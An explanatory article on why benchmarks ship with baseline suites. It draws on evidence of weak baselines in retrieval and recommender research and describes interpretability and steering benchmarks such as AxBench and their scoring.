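# Interpretability and safety benchmarks that ship with built-in baselines

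## What it means for a benchmark to ship with baselines

A benchmark in machine learning is a set of data together with a metric, the rule that turns a method's output into a number. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 24 AI benchmarks, follows earlier work in also requiring that a community of researchers has adopted the data and metric as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". Some benchmarks also come with a baseline suite, a set of comparison methods that the benchmark's makers have already run and supply as code, trained models or published scores. Several benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots) now include one, both in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and in safety research.

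Baseline suites exist because the author of a new method usually picks what to compare it with, and a free choice of comparisons can make almost any method look good. Suppose a researcher makes a chatbot answer in formal English by adjusting its internal numbers while it runs. A judge finds that 50 of its answers to 100 questions are both formal and to the point, compared with 20 when the same numbers are adjusted at random. If her paper reports only those two figures, she can accurately claim that her method is two and a half times as good as its comparison. But a user who wanted formal answers would simply type "answer in formal English" above the question, which yields 70.

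*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning solver with a slow, precise standard one, even though standard solvers also run faster when a rougher answer is acceptable. Others used a standard solver far slower than the best one available for that equation. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard solver, and it did better than the machine-learning method in seven. The ten came mainly from highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, though highly cited papers are the ones other researchers build on.

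The evidence from feature selection (choosing which columns of a dataset to feed to a model) is weaker. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) reviewed 28 studies in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* and found that the new methods beat every baseline on 78% of the datasets, on average. The figure was 100% for studies from before 2010, which used an average of 2.6 baselines, and 68.5% for those from 2020 onwards, which used 7.7. We would expect this pattern if comparing a method with fewer baselines makes it look better. But the trend is only suggestive, because the field also matured over those years and Ebiele and colleagues recorded each study's most favourable configuration.

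The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats a baseline as an experimental control and warns that an unfair one can make a good method look weak. This usually happens when an author spends weeks tuning one method and leaves its rival on default settings. The textbook recommends giving the baseline at least as much care and computing time as the new method gets, and stating the budget.

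### The parts of a benchmark

To turn the formal-English example into a benchmark, its makers first have to define the task, which is to make the chatbot answer formally without losing track of the question. They then divide the data into a training set for building a method, a validation set for adjusting it and a test set for the final score. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) includes a fixed split with no overlap between the sets, because a method adjusted on the test questions gets credit for having seen them. Some makers also keep a private test set that only their own server can score, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do for interpretability methods in *MIB*.

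The metric in the example is the judge's count. Having the judge consider relevance affects which method wins, because a judge who ignored it would reward a chatbot that replied to everything with the same stiff sentence. The baseline suite would include the random adjustment, the typed instruction, and perhaps a version of the chatbot retrained on formal text.

The last part is the submission route, which is how new results are added to the record. It may be a server that runs the evaluation and posts the score on a public leaderboard. Often there is no formal route, so researchers download the benchmark, run it themselves and publish their results.

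### How firmly the baselines are built in

The loosest way to ship baselines is to include a table of scores in the paper that introduces the benchmark. A later author can copy the scores for prompting and compare them with a new method's, but can't check them or rerun the baseline on a newer model without reimplementing it. Reuel and colleagues found that 17 of the 24 benchmarks they assessed had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original paper's results, and that four had scripts for only some of the results.

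Runnable code is better. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), for instance, lets a user swap one method for another by changing a line in a configuration file, so a comparison takes little work beyond the computing time. A benchmark can also come with trained models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 200 trained networks of the kind it tests. Releasing models spares users the training, which is often the most demanding step, and removes the suspicion that a rival trained the baseline badly.

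The strictest way to ship baselines is with an evaluation script that runs them every time it scores a new method. The inventor of the formal-English method would then see prompting's score of 70 next to her own 50, even if she hadn't asked for it, though she would still decide what to report in her paper.

Few suites can force authors to report the built-in baselines. Maintainers can reject a leaderboard entry, but they cannot stop an author from publishing her own table elsewhere. Journals and conferences could, though they mostly have only checklists to work with. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, includes an item on appropriate baselines and how authors trained and optimized them, but an author can complete it and still have chosen poor baselines. Most "requirements" in this area are therefore defaults, which still have some influence.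 Once the script has computed the score for prompting, an author has to leave it out deliberately, and a reviewer who knows the suite can ask why it is missing.

When a benchmark ships with baselines, its developers, rather than the researchers who use it, choose which methods to compare against and how well to tune them. Any mistake the developers make carries over into every paper that uses the benchmark.

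### Floors, incumbents and ceilings

The comparisons in a suite serve different purposes. A floor control is an uninformative method, such as the random adjustment above, that shows what score is possible without learning anything relevant. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses networks with some parts frozen at random values as floor controls. Beating the floor is a modest achievement, but published results often don't show whether a method has done it. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review of machine-learning papers, concluded that in 91% of cases the reported results could not support a claim that the method beat an uninformed guess. Outperforming every listed competitor is not enough to support that claim, because the competitors can all do worse than guessing.

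An incumbent baseline is the method a practitioner would use anyway. For controlling a chatbot, that means prompting or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the wanted behaviour), and *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes both. Someone who just wants the job done has no obvious reason to use a method that performs worse than the incumbent, though it may still be worth having for other reasons. Wu and colleagues point out that users can get around prompting and fine-tuning with jailbreaks (inputs crafted to defeat a model's restrictions), and that neither technique gives much insight into how the model works. A benchmark that scores only the quality of the answers gives a method no credit for resisting jailbreaks or providing more insight into the model.

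A reference ceiling stands for the best achievable result. In the formal-English case it might be a set of answers by a professional editor, which the judge scores at 80. With a floor and a ceiling in hand, one can put any method on a common scale:

normalized score = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 equals the floor and a score of 1 equals the ceiling, though scores can fall outside that range. The new method's score is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.50, and prompting's is (70 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.83. Because the units cancel, one can average scores across tasks with different raw metrics.

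The result depends heavily on the two reference points. Suppose the makers replace the editor with a hurried volunteer who scores 60, or take as their floor the lowest number the metric allows, which is 0, instead of the 20 that random adjustment earns:

| Floor | Ceiling | New method | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (random adjustment) | 80 (editor) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 20 (random adjustment) | 60 (volunteer) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
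| 0 (metric's minimum) | 80 (editor) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0 (metric's minimum) | 60 (volunteer) | 0.83 | 1.17 |

The method is the same in the first and last rows, but its score rises from 0.50 to 0.83, which is what prompting scored on the correct scale. Prompting's score of 1.25 shows that the ceiling is too low, and an author who left prompting out would not have that warning.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the simplest case of a baseline that is too low. Accuracy can in principle drop to 0%, but random guessing averages 50% on a dataset with two equally common classes. Even 50% can be too low when researchers try many prompts and report the best one, as they often do when testing language models. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) therefore compares the best prompt with the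 best of equally many random guessers. On 100 two-way questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. Of the 255 results in the paper that beat the usual random baseline, 56 (22%) failed to beat the stronger one. The share is probably smaller in easier settings, because the experiments used hard tasks and heavily compressed models.

A benchmark's upper baseline can be too low, as in research on Atari video games. Scores there are conventionally scaled so that a random player gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. Rainbow, a leading game-playing program of the time, had a median score of about 200% on this scale. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the tester's scores with human world records, and the median fell to 4.2%. Both figures are correct, but Rainbow looks superhuman only when compared with the tester.

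A very small denominator causes another problem. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a testbed, tried dividing each program's score by that of a random player. The random player scores close to zero in Freeway, so learning programs with raw scores of 10 to 20 had normalized scores in the thousands, and one such game can dominate an average across games.

The ceiling can also be a published score rather than an ideal. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the ceiling at the published score of a deep learning method and the floor at the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the most common answer. They had a language model write a baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks from leading science journals. The median baseline covered 95.5% of the distance from floor to ceiling,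 and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. Some of these baselines are simple only in a loose sense, since the language model could train neural networks and used a neural network library in 47 of 157 scored attempts. Even so, each attempt ran without pretrained models, on ordinary processors and for at most half an hour, so the baselines are still a low bar for a new method.

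### What the benchmarks test

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, roughly word fragments, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Every layer represents the token as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Nearly all the methods below involve reading or changing activations.

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector that represents a concept. One method of finding such a vector that takes little compute is difference-in-means (DiffMean), which subtracts the average activation on examples that lack the concept from the average on examples that contain it.

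A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts whether a concept is present. Researchers train it on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary; each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength, is a latent. Karvonen and colleagues give the basic version, for an activation x:

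h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first step computes the strengths h of all the latents, using ReLU to set negative values to zero, and the second rebuilds the activation x as x̂. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance. Reconstruction is commonly measured by "loss recovered", which compares the model's prediction error when x̂ replaces x with its error in two other cases. The score is 1 if the error matches that of the unmodified model, and 0 if it matches the error when zeros replace the activation.

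A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given task. Researchers commonly test a circuit with activation patching, which means overwriting the components outside it with their activations on a different input and checking whether the model still behaves as before. Mueller and colleagues score the outcome on the same kind of scale, with the full model at 1 and a model with every component overwritten at 0. Computing the score requires running the fully overwritten model, so the metric builds in one of the comparisons.

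Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The data to be removed form the forget set, and a separate retain set is used to check that the model keeps its other knowledge. The natural ceiling for an unlearning method is a retain model, which is trained only on the retain set. Producing one would mean retraining for every deletion request, and Dorna and colleagues note that this expense is why people want unlearning methods.

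## Built-in baselines in information retrieval and recommender research

Information retrieval researchers study search engines, and recommender researchers study systems that suggest films, songs or products. Both groups have long used shared datasets and metrics, but for years most authors picked their own baselines. Researchers who later reviewed the published results found that many of the reported gains had not accumulated into better systems.

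### A decade of search results

Much of the evidence on retrieval comes from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. A TREC collection consists of documents, a set of queries (called "topics") and relevance judgements, which record the documents that human assessors considered relevant to each query. Participating teams submit a run, which is a ranked list of documents for every query, and TREC keeps the runs and their scores. Researchers who use the collection years later can therefore look up how well the original entrants did.

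The usual metric is average precision (AP). For each relevant document in a query's ranked list, precision is the fraction of documents up to and including that one that are relevant. The query's AP is the sum of these fractions divided by the total number of relevant documents. A list with all the relevant documents at the top scores 1. A system's overall score is its mean AP across queries.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores in 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the main search tasks did not rise over the period. Only three papers reported a result above the best automatic run that TREC had received when the collection was new. Terrier, a free search engine, scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the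 results published since Terrier's release in 2005. Scores did rise on one task, finding the key web pages on a broad subject.

Nobody seems to have noticed the lack of progress at the time. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), the companion conference paper, attributes this to researchers reporting only their own experiments. Comparing results across papers would have been difficult anyway, because the 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 base collections.

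Later authors often overstated this work by citing it as proof that search had stopped improving. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, pointed out that the original plots mixed short queries of a few words with long descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and that the best TREC runs usually used the long descriptions. When they compared short queries only with short queries, they found that published results had beaten the best TREC score more than once across the collections, and that most had done so on two of them. Weak baselines were still common in the published papers. The field had therefore made some progress, but readers couldn't tell from a paper's claimed improvement whether that paper had contributed to it.

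### Why a gain over a weak baseline can vanish

Gains are additive if a technique that improves one system also improves a better one. They often aren't, because the better system already does what the technique does.

Suppose someone searches for "car recall", and three documents are relevant. Documents A and B use the word "car" prominently, while C mostly uses "automobile". A plain keyword search ranks A first, B fourth and C tenth. A researcher's new method recognizes synonyms, which moves C up to second and pushes B down to fifth. Average precision (AP) rises from 0.60 to 0.87.

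But for decades search engines have had another way to find C, called query expansion. It runs the search once, picks out words that are common in the top results, and searches again with those words added. If A also mentions "automobile", query expansion finds C without the new method. Adding the new method then gives synonyms too much weight, which lifts an irrelevant page about automobile insurance from third place to second and drops C to third.

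| System | Ranks of A, B, C | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1, 4, 10 | (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.60 |
| Keyword search + new method | 1, 5, 2 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87 |
| Query expansion | 1, 5, 2 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87 |
| Query expansion + new method | 1, 5, 3 | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76 |

A paper that reported only the first two rows would be accurate, and its method would still make a good search engine worse.

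Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took 71 runs submitted to TREC and applied nine variants of diversification, which reorders results so that the top of the list covers different meanings of the query. The most successful variant, which used TREC's own list of each query's subtopics, significantly improved 95% of the weak runs, 69% of the medium ones and 30% of the strong ones. Seven of the nine variants didn't significantly improve any strong runs, and five made some significantly worse. There were only ten strong runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but the decline is steep. The strong runs still had room to improve, since an ideal reordering would have scored 24% better on average than the diversified runs.

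Gains do sometimes add up. Kharazmi and colleagues report that Armstrong's group found older techniques, such as stemming (treating "recalls" and "recalled" as the same word), to be additive on average within one search engine, though not in every combination. The only way to know whether a technique's gain adds to a strong baseline is to test it on one. Testing on many weak baselines helped only a little, mostly by making it less likely that the technique would do serious harm.

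### The neural models on Robust04

By 2018 many retrieval researchers had switched to neural networks, and the argument about baselines started again. It centred on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with 249 judged queries. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018), an opinion piece, compared results from two new neural papers at leading conferences with a carefully tuned version of RM3, an established query expansion method. The first paper's best model had an average precision of 0.2971, against 0.2973 for RM3, and the second paper's best model had 0.272, against 0.2991. The second paper had called its keyword baselines "very strong", but its plain keyword baseline scored 0.238, while Lin's tuned version of the same method scored 0.2528. Lin acknowledged that the second paper's main experiments were on a different collection.

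In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) reviewed all the papers they could find that reported results on Robust04 to see how common weak baselines were. In 36 of 109 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median run from the original 2004 evaluation. In 65 (60%), even the best result was below RM3 with its default settings. Only six papers beat the best run of 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or theory and didn't aim for a high score, but that doesn't excuse below-median baselines in a third of all the papers.

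Yang and colleagues then combined each of five neural models' scores with those of a tuned RM3 baseline. Only DRMM gave a significant improvement, raising AP from 0.3033 to 0.3152, a gain of 0.012. In the paper that introduced DRMM, it had raised AP from 0.255 to 0.279 over a keyword search, a gain of 0.024. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but about half of the original gain seems to have remained.

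Yang and colleagues used only one toolkit's versions of the neural models, but *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a later study reached the same result with more models and entirely different code. The more serious limit is that all these experiments gave the neural models very little training data. MS MARCO, a dataset built from questions typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, has about 500,000 training queries for ranking short passages. Models based on BERT, an early pretrained language model, came to dominate on that dataset. The sceptics were right that the published evidence for neural retrieval was poor, but they could infer little from that about how well it would eventually work.

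### Simple recommenders against neural ones

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) raised similar doubts about recommender research in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* They collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed deep learning methods for recommending a short list of items. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could get working code and at least one of its datasets, and seven papers (39%) passed.

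They then compared the seven methods with simple ones, such as recommending what similar users had chosen, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%, but a tuned linear model called SLIM matched or slightly exceeded it on some measures. An extended study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

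In one case, even a floor control would have revealed the problem. The experimenters hid one item each user had chosen and checked whether it appeared in the recommender's top five. On a dataset of product reviews, a neural method found the item for 42% of users. Recommending the most popular items to everyone, a baseline the original paper didn't include, found it for 54%.

Supplying the data isn't enough either. The paper that introduced SpectralCF, another neural method, came with its own split of a film-ratings dataset into training and test sets. On that split, SpectralCF found about 50% more of the hidden items than the best simple method. But random sampling would be very unlikely to produce the distribution of popular items in that test set. On a fresh random split, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular items. The original authors did not explain the odd split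 when asked.

#### A dispute over matrix factorization

The longest argument was about matrix factorization, which gives each user and each item a vector and predicts how much the user will like the item from their dot product (the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products). *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) argued that the dot product was too simple and replaced it with a neural network. Its combined model, NeuMF, became a standard baseline for later neural papers. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues saw this as a way for weak baselines to spread, because a new network can beat an older one even when neither beats a well-tuned simple method.

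Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, repeated the original experiment, which they could do exactly because the 2017 authors had released their data splits and evaluation code. Each method ranks a user's hidden item together with 100 random ones, and the score is the share of users whose item lands in the top ten:

| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
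|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.4535 | 0.2740 |
| NeuMF | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| Matrix factorization, as run by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 0.7111 | 0.8762 |
| Matrix factorization, as run by Rendle and colleagues | 0.7294 | 0.8895 |

When the first group of critics ran matrix factorization, it roughly tied with NeuMF (third row). A second group trained it differently, with careful tuning, and it clearly beat NeuMF. If the first group's version had become the official baseline, it would also have been too weak.

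In theory a neural network can approximate any function, including the dot product, but Rendle and colleagues found that learning the dot product accurately takes a large network and a lot of data. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*, replied with a mathematical analysis in which the two approaches have similar expressive power when the models are large enough, and which one generalizes better depends on the setting. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*, extended the comparison to several evaluation criteria. Neither approach has proved better in every case, but the original evidence that the dot product was holding recommenders back no longer stands.

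#### What the Netflix Prize did differently

Baselines can be poorly tuned even on a shared benchmark. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) examined MovieLens 10M, a set of film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years. Methods are scored by root mean square error (RMSE), the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. Earlier papers had listed Bayesian matrix factorization among the worst methods, with an RMSE of 0.8197, while the best new method had reached 0.7634. Rendle and colleagues reran the Bayesian method and got 0.7633. With additions known for almost a decade, it reached 0.7485.

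These papers had followed good practice, with searches for good settings, tests of statistical significance and, often, released code. But a significance test measures how much results vary within one setup, not whether the setup is poor, and rerunning the code reproduces the same poor result. Rendle and colleagues suspect that much depends on experience, such as knowing when to widen a search or how to prepare the data. They had plenty of experience themselves, since Koren had introduced one of the methods they reran and Rendle had written the software. So 0.7485 is a fair estimate of what the old methods can do, but perhaps not of what an ordinary research group would get from them.

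The Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, had more trustworthy baselines than MovieLens. Entrants kept improving plain matrix factorization, and its error on the contest's hidden ratings fell from 0.9094 in a 2007 paper to 0.8985. The best combined entries took a year to improve by 0.01. Contestants got credit for lowering the error by any method, so tuning an old one was worth their time, whereas researchers working on MovieLens needed something new to publish. Both datasets had a clear metric and protocol, and Rendle and colleagues think this difference in incentives explains why only one had trustworthy baselines. With only two cases to compare, other explanations are possible, but theirs fits the details well.

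### What the two fields built

The first remedy in retrieval was EvaluatIR, a website that Armstrong's group launched in 2009. Researchers could upload a run and compare it statistically with a large archive of old and new runs, and reviewers could use it to check a paper's claims. Two years later, its makers wrote in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure* (Zobel, Webber and colleagues, 2011) that uptake "appears to be slow". In 2018, Lin reported that EvaluatIR had never been widely adopted and that several similar efforts had also failed.

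The site's makers anticipated part of this problem in 2009, when they wrote that few new methods were competitive with established systems, so researchers who used the site would risk having their papers rejected. Lin describes this as a collective action problem, in which a researcher who adopts a stricter standard alone publishes less for the same effort. He proposed that a new leaderboard run submitted code itself on hidden test data, and that conference chairs refuse papers with weak baselines, as they already refuse plagiarized ones. Bassani's *Towards a Repository for Information Retrieval Runs* describes a newer archive, ranxhub, which connects to a software library for comparing runs.

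The MS MARCO leaderboards attracted far more use than EvaluatIR. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, counted 161 submissions for passage ranking and 116 for document ranking by April 2022. The test queries are public but the relevance judgements are not, so researchers have to submit a run to get a score. First place also brought prestige, which EvaluatIR never offered. Some organizations submitted under vague names so they could see their score before deciding whether to identify themselves.

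Popularity also created a risk that participants would gradually tune their systems to the hidden test set without meaning to, since they could learn something about it from every published score. Releasing code makes this worse, because if ten groups rerun the leading system with trivial changes, one of them will probably beat it by luck and appear to have advanced the field. The organizers therefore asked each team to submit at most two runs in 30 days and none that differed only in small details. They also had teams encrypt their runs so that nobody could combine the top entries. An analysis that resampled the test queries found the rankings stable, but Lin and colleagues say they can't attribute this to their rules. RTEB, a retrieval benchmark that Hugging Face launched in 2025, keeps whole datasets private alongside its open ones.

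BEIR, a collection of retrieval datasets from different subject areas that Thakur and colleagues published in 2021, made the keyword method BM25 the default comparison. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the document's length. It has two main settings and needs no training. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) collects published scores on five of the datasets, measured by nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. BM25 beat two neural retrievers, ANCE and TAS-B, on three of the five. A newer neural retriever, BGE-M3, beat BM25 on all five, scoring 0.375 to BM25's 0.236 on financial questions, for example. Lin had argued in 2018 that keyword methods like BM25 shouldn't count as competitive baselines.

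The main response in recommender research was to build open-source toolkits such as RecBole and Elliot, which put many recommenders into one framework with common data handling and metrics. They remove much of the work of running a baseline and the risk of accidentally scoring two methods differently. Users still choose which methods to include and how widely to search for good settings, the two choices that had gone wrong before. There are many baselines to choose from. The 903 papers in *RecBaselines2023* (2023) used 363 different baseline models, with an average of about six per paper.

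### Baseline quality in 2025 and 2026

Baselines are now much easier to rerun, but there is less sign that authors agree on how strong they should be. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a benchmark for searching texts on Indian knowledge systems, includes its BM25 ranking as a file and a script to rescore it. It fixes BM25's two settings in advance instead of tuning them on the evaluation questions. This avoids fitting the baseline to the test data, but a new method tuned on other data starts with an advantage over it.

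The name BM25 can refer to different versions of the method. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) compared two versions on six groups of retrieval tasks and found averages of 35.1 and 34.3 on the same metric, multiplied here by 100. The version with the lower average scored higher in two of the six groups. A new method's claimed gain may be no larger than this difference of less than a point, so authors have to say which version they used.

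BM25 is still hard to beat in some specialized areas. In *FormBench* (2026), which covers patents for chemical and similar formulations, BM25 scored 0.375 on one document set, while the best general-purpose neural model scored 0.232 without further training. *FormBench* generated its queries from the passages, so the two share vocabulary, which favours a keyword method. Four commercial models scored below 0.01, but an error in running them could explain scores that low, so the results aren't enough to conclude that the models are useless for patents.

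Recommender researchers are still checking one another's baselines. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) applies much the same design as the 2019 work to models that try to infer what a user is looking for. It tests whether the published results can be reproduced from the authors' own materials, and compares the models with traditional ones after systematic tuning. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) cites replication papers from the field's main conference in 2023, 2024 and 2025, including one on a method commonly used as a baseline. Researchers can now publish replications there, which should make improving an old method more rewarding.

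### What carries over to AI safety

The additivity problem also applies to methods for controlling language models. In the formal-English example, a steering method that helps an unprompted chatbot may add nothing once the user has typed the instruction, or may make the answers worse. To find out, researchers have to run steering and prompting together rather than only score them separately, just as Yang and colleagues added neural models to RM3.

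The lesson about incentives should also apply to safety benchmarks. They could accept a better prompt or a better-tuned probe as an entry in its own right, which would give people a reason to keep improving the baselines after the first release. Machine learning conference chairs could also adopt Lin's rule, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a weak baseline.

The way these fields settle disputes about baselines is harder to apply to interpretability and safety. Retrieval researchers could show that RM3 was better than its reputation because human assessors had already decided which documents were relevant. Recommender researchers could check predictions against the item a user actually chose. Both standards exist independently of the methods under test, though neither is perfect. MS MARCO, for example, has only about one judged passage per training query, so a system can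 lose credit for finding a good answer that no assessor looked at.

Some safety benchmarks have something comparable. Unlearning methods can be compared with a retain model, at least in experiments small enough to train one, and a judge can read a steered chatbot's answers. Interpretability research often has no such standard. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's latents against one and have to rely on indirect metrics. If a method then loses to a simple baseline, either the method or the metric may be at fault, and tuning the baseline more carefully won't show which.

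## Steering benchmarks that include prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, tests methods for making a chatbot work a given concept into its answers. It compares prompting and fine-tuning with eight activation-based steering methods, and on average both beat all eight. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many interpretability researchers had hoped would be good for steering, scored lower than DiffMean, which needs much less compute. Researchers have since disputed the SAE result, and several have built other steering benchmarks.

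### How AxBench makes its examples

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, gives each latent a short label written by a language model, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using the instruction-tuned version of both models. This choice of concepts gives SAEs an advantage, because each concept already has a latent that is supposed to represent it, while the other activation-based methods have to learn each concept from examples.

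GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 72 positive examples for each concept by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into each answer. All concepts share the same 72 negative examples, which are Gemma's answers to other instructions. The full set of 144 training examples costs less than a cent per concept.

The test set for detection also contains hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a banking concept, a hard negative might be an answer that mentions a river bank. A detector that only detects the word "bank" would wrongly flag it.

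The positive and ordinary negative examples differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, which mix prose, code and mathematics, while the positives use only the genre that suits the concept. A detector can therefore earn some of its score by distinguishing GPT-4o-mini's style from Gemma's, or code from prose. The hard negatives guard against the first shortcut because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, but they make up only part of the test set.

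### From a direction to a steering score

DiffMean shows how one direction can serve for both detection and steering. If h⁺ stands for the activations on tokens in the positive examples and h⁻ for those in the negative examples, the direction is

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

which AxBench then scales to length 1. To detect the concept, one takes the dot product h · w at each token, and a high value suggests that the concept is present. To steer, one adds a multiple of w to the activation:

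h′ = h + αw

If the strength α is too low, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too high, the model drifts off the question or repeats itself. Wu and colleagues therefore try 14 strengths for each concept and each method except prompting and fine-tuning, which have no strength to choose. They draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests, and have the model answer each one at each strength. They use five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score, so a lucky result on the first five doesn't inflate the score.

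GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (c), whether it relates to the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings would be 1.33. The only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Because the lowest nonzero score is 1, a method that averages 0.165 must have scored 0 on at least 83% of its answers.

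### What the scores show

AxBench includes three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, but it took so much compute that Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts. LoRA trains small matrices that are added to some of the weights. LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a small edit to the activations at four layers.

The other trained methods each find a single direction. ReFT-r1 comes from the same paper as the benchmark. The supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained to make the positive answers more likely. "SAE, selected" uses the training examples, rather than the Neuronpedia labels, to pick the latent that best separates positives from negatives.

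Each detection score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The last column averages all four settings.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
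| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE, selected | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – | – |

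The bag-of-words baseline counts the words in a passage without using the model's activations, yet it scores within 0.03 of the best detector. Either the concepts are mostly about particular words, or GPT-4o-mini's examples contain words that give the concept away. Wu and colleagues give some support to both explanations, saying that Neuronpedia's labels tend towards single tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that word counts benefit from statistical biases in generated text. So a detection score above 0.9 on AxBench is weak evidence that a method has found anything beyond vocabulary.

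Good detectors can also be very poor at steering, because the model may not use the information they detect. The linear probe's detection score is within 0.002 of DiffMean's, but its steering score is less than half of DiffMean's. Using labelled examples to pick SAE latents raises their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers their steering score.

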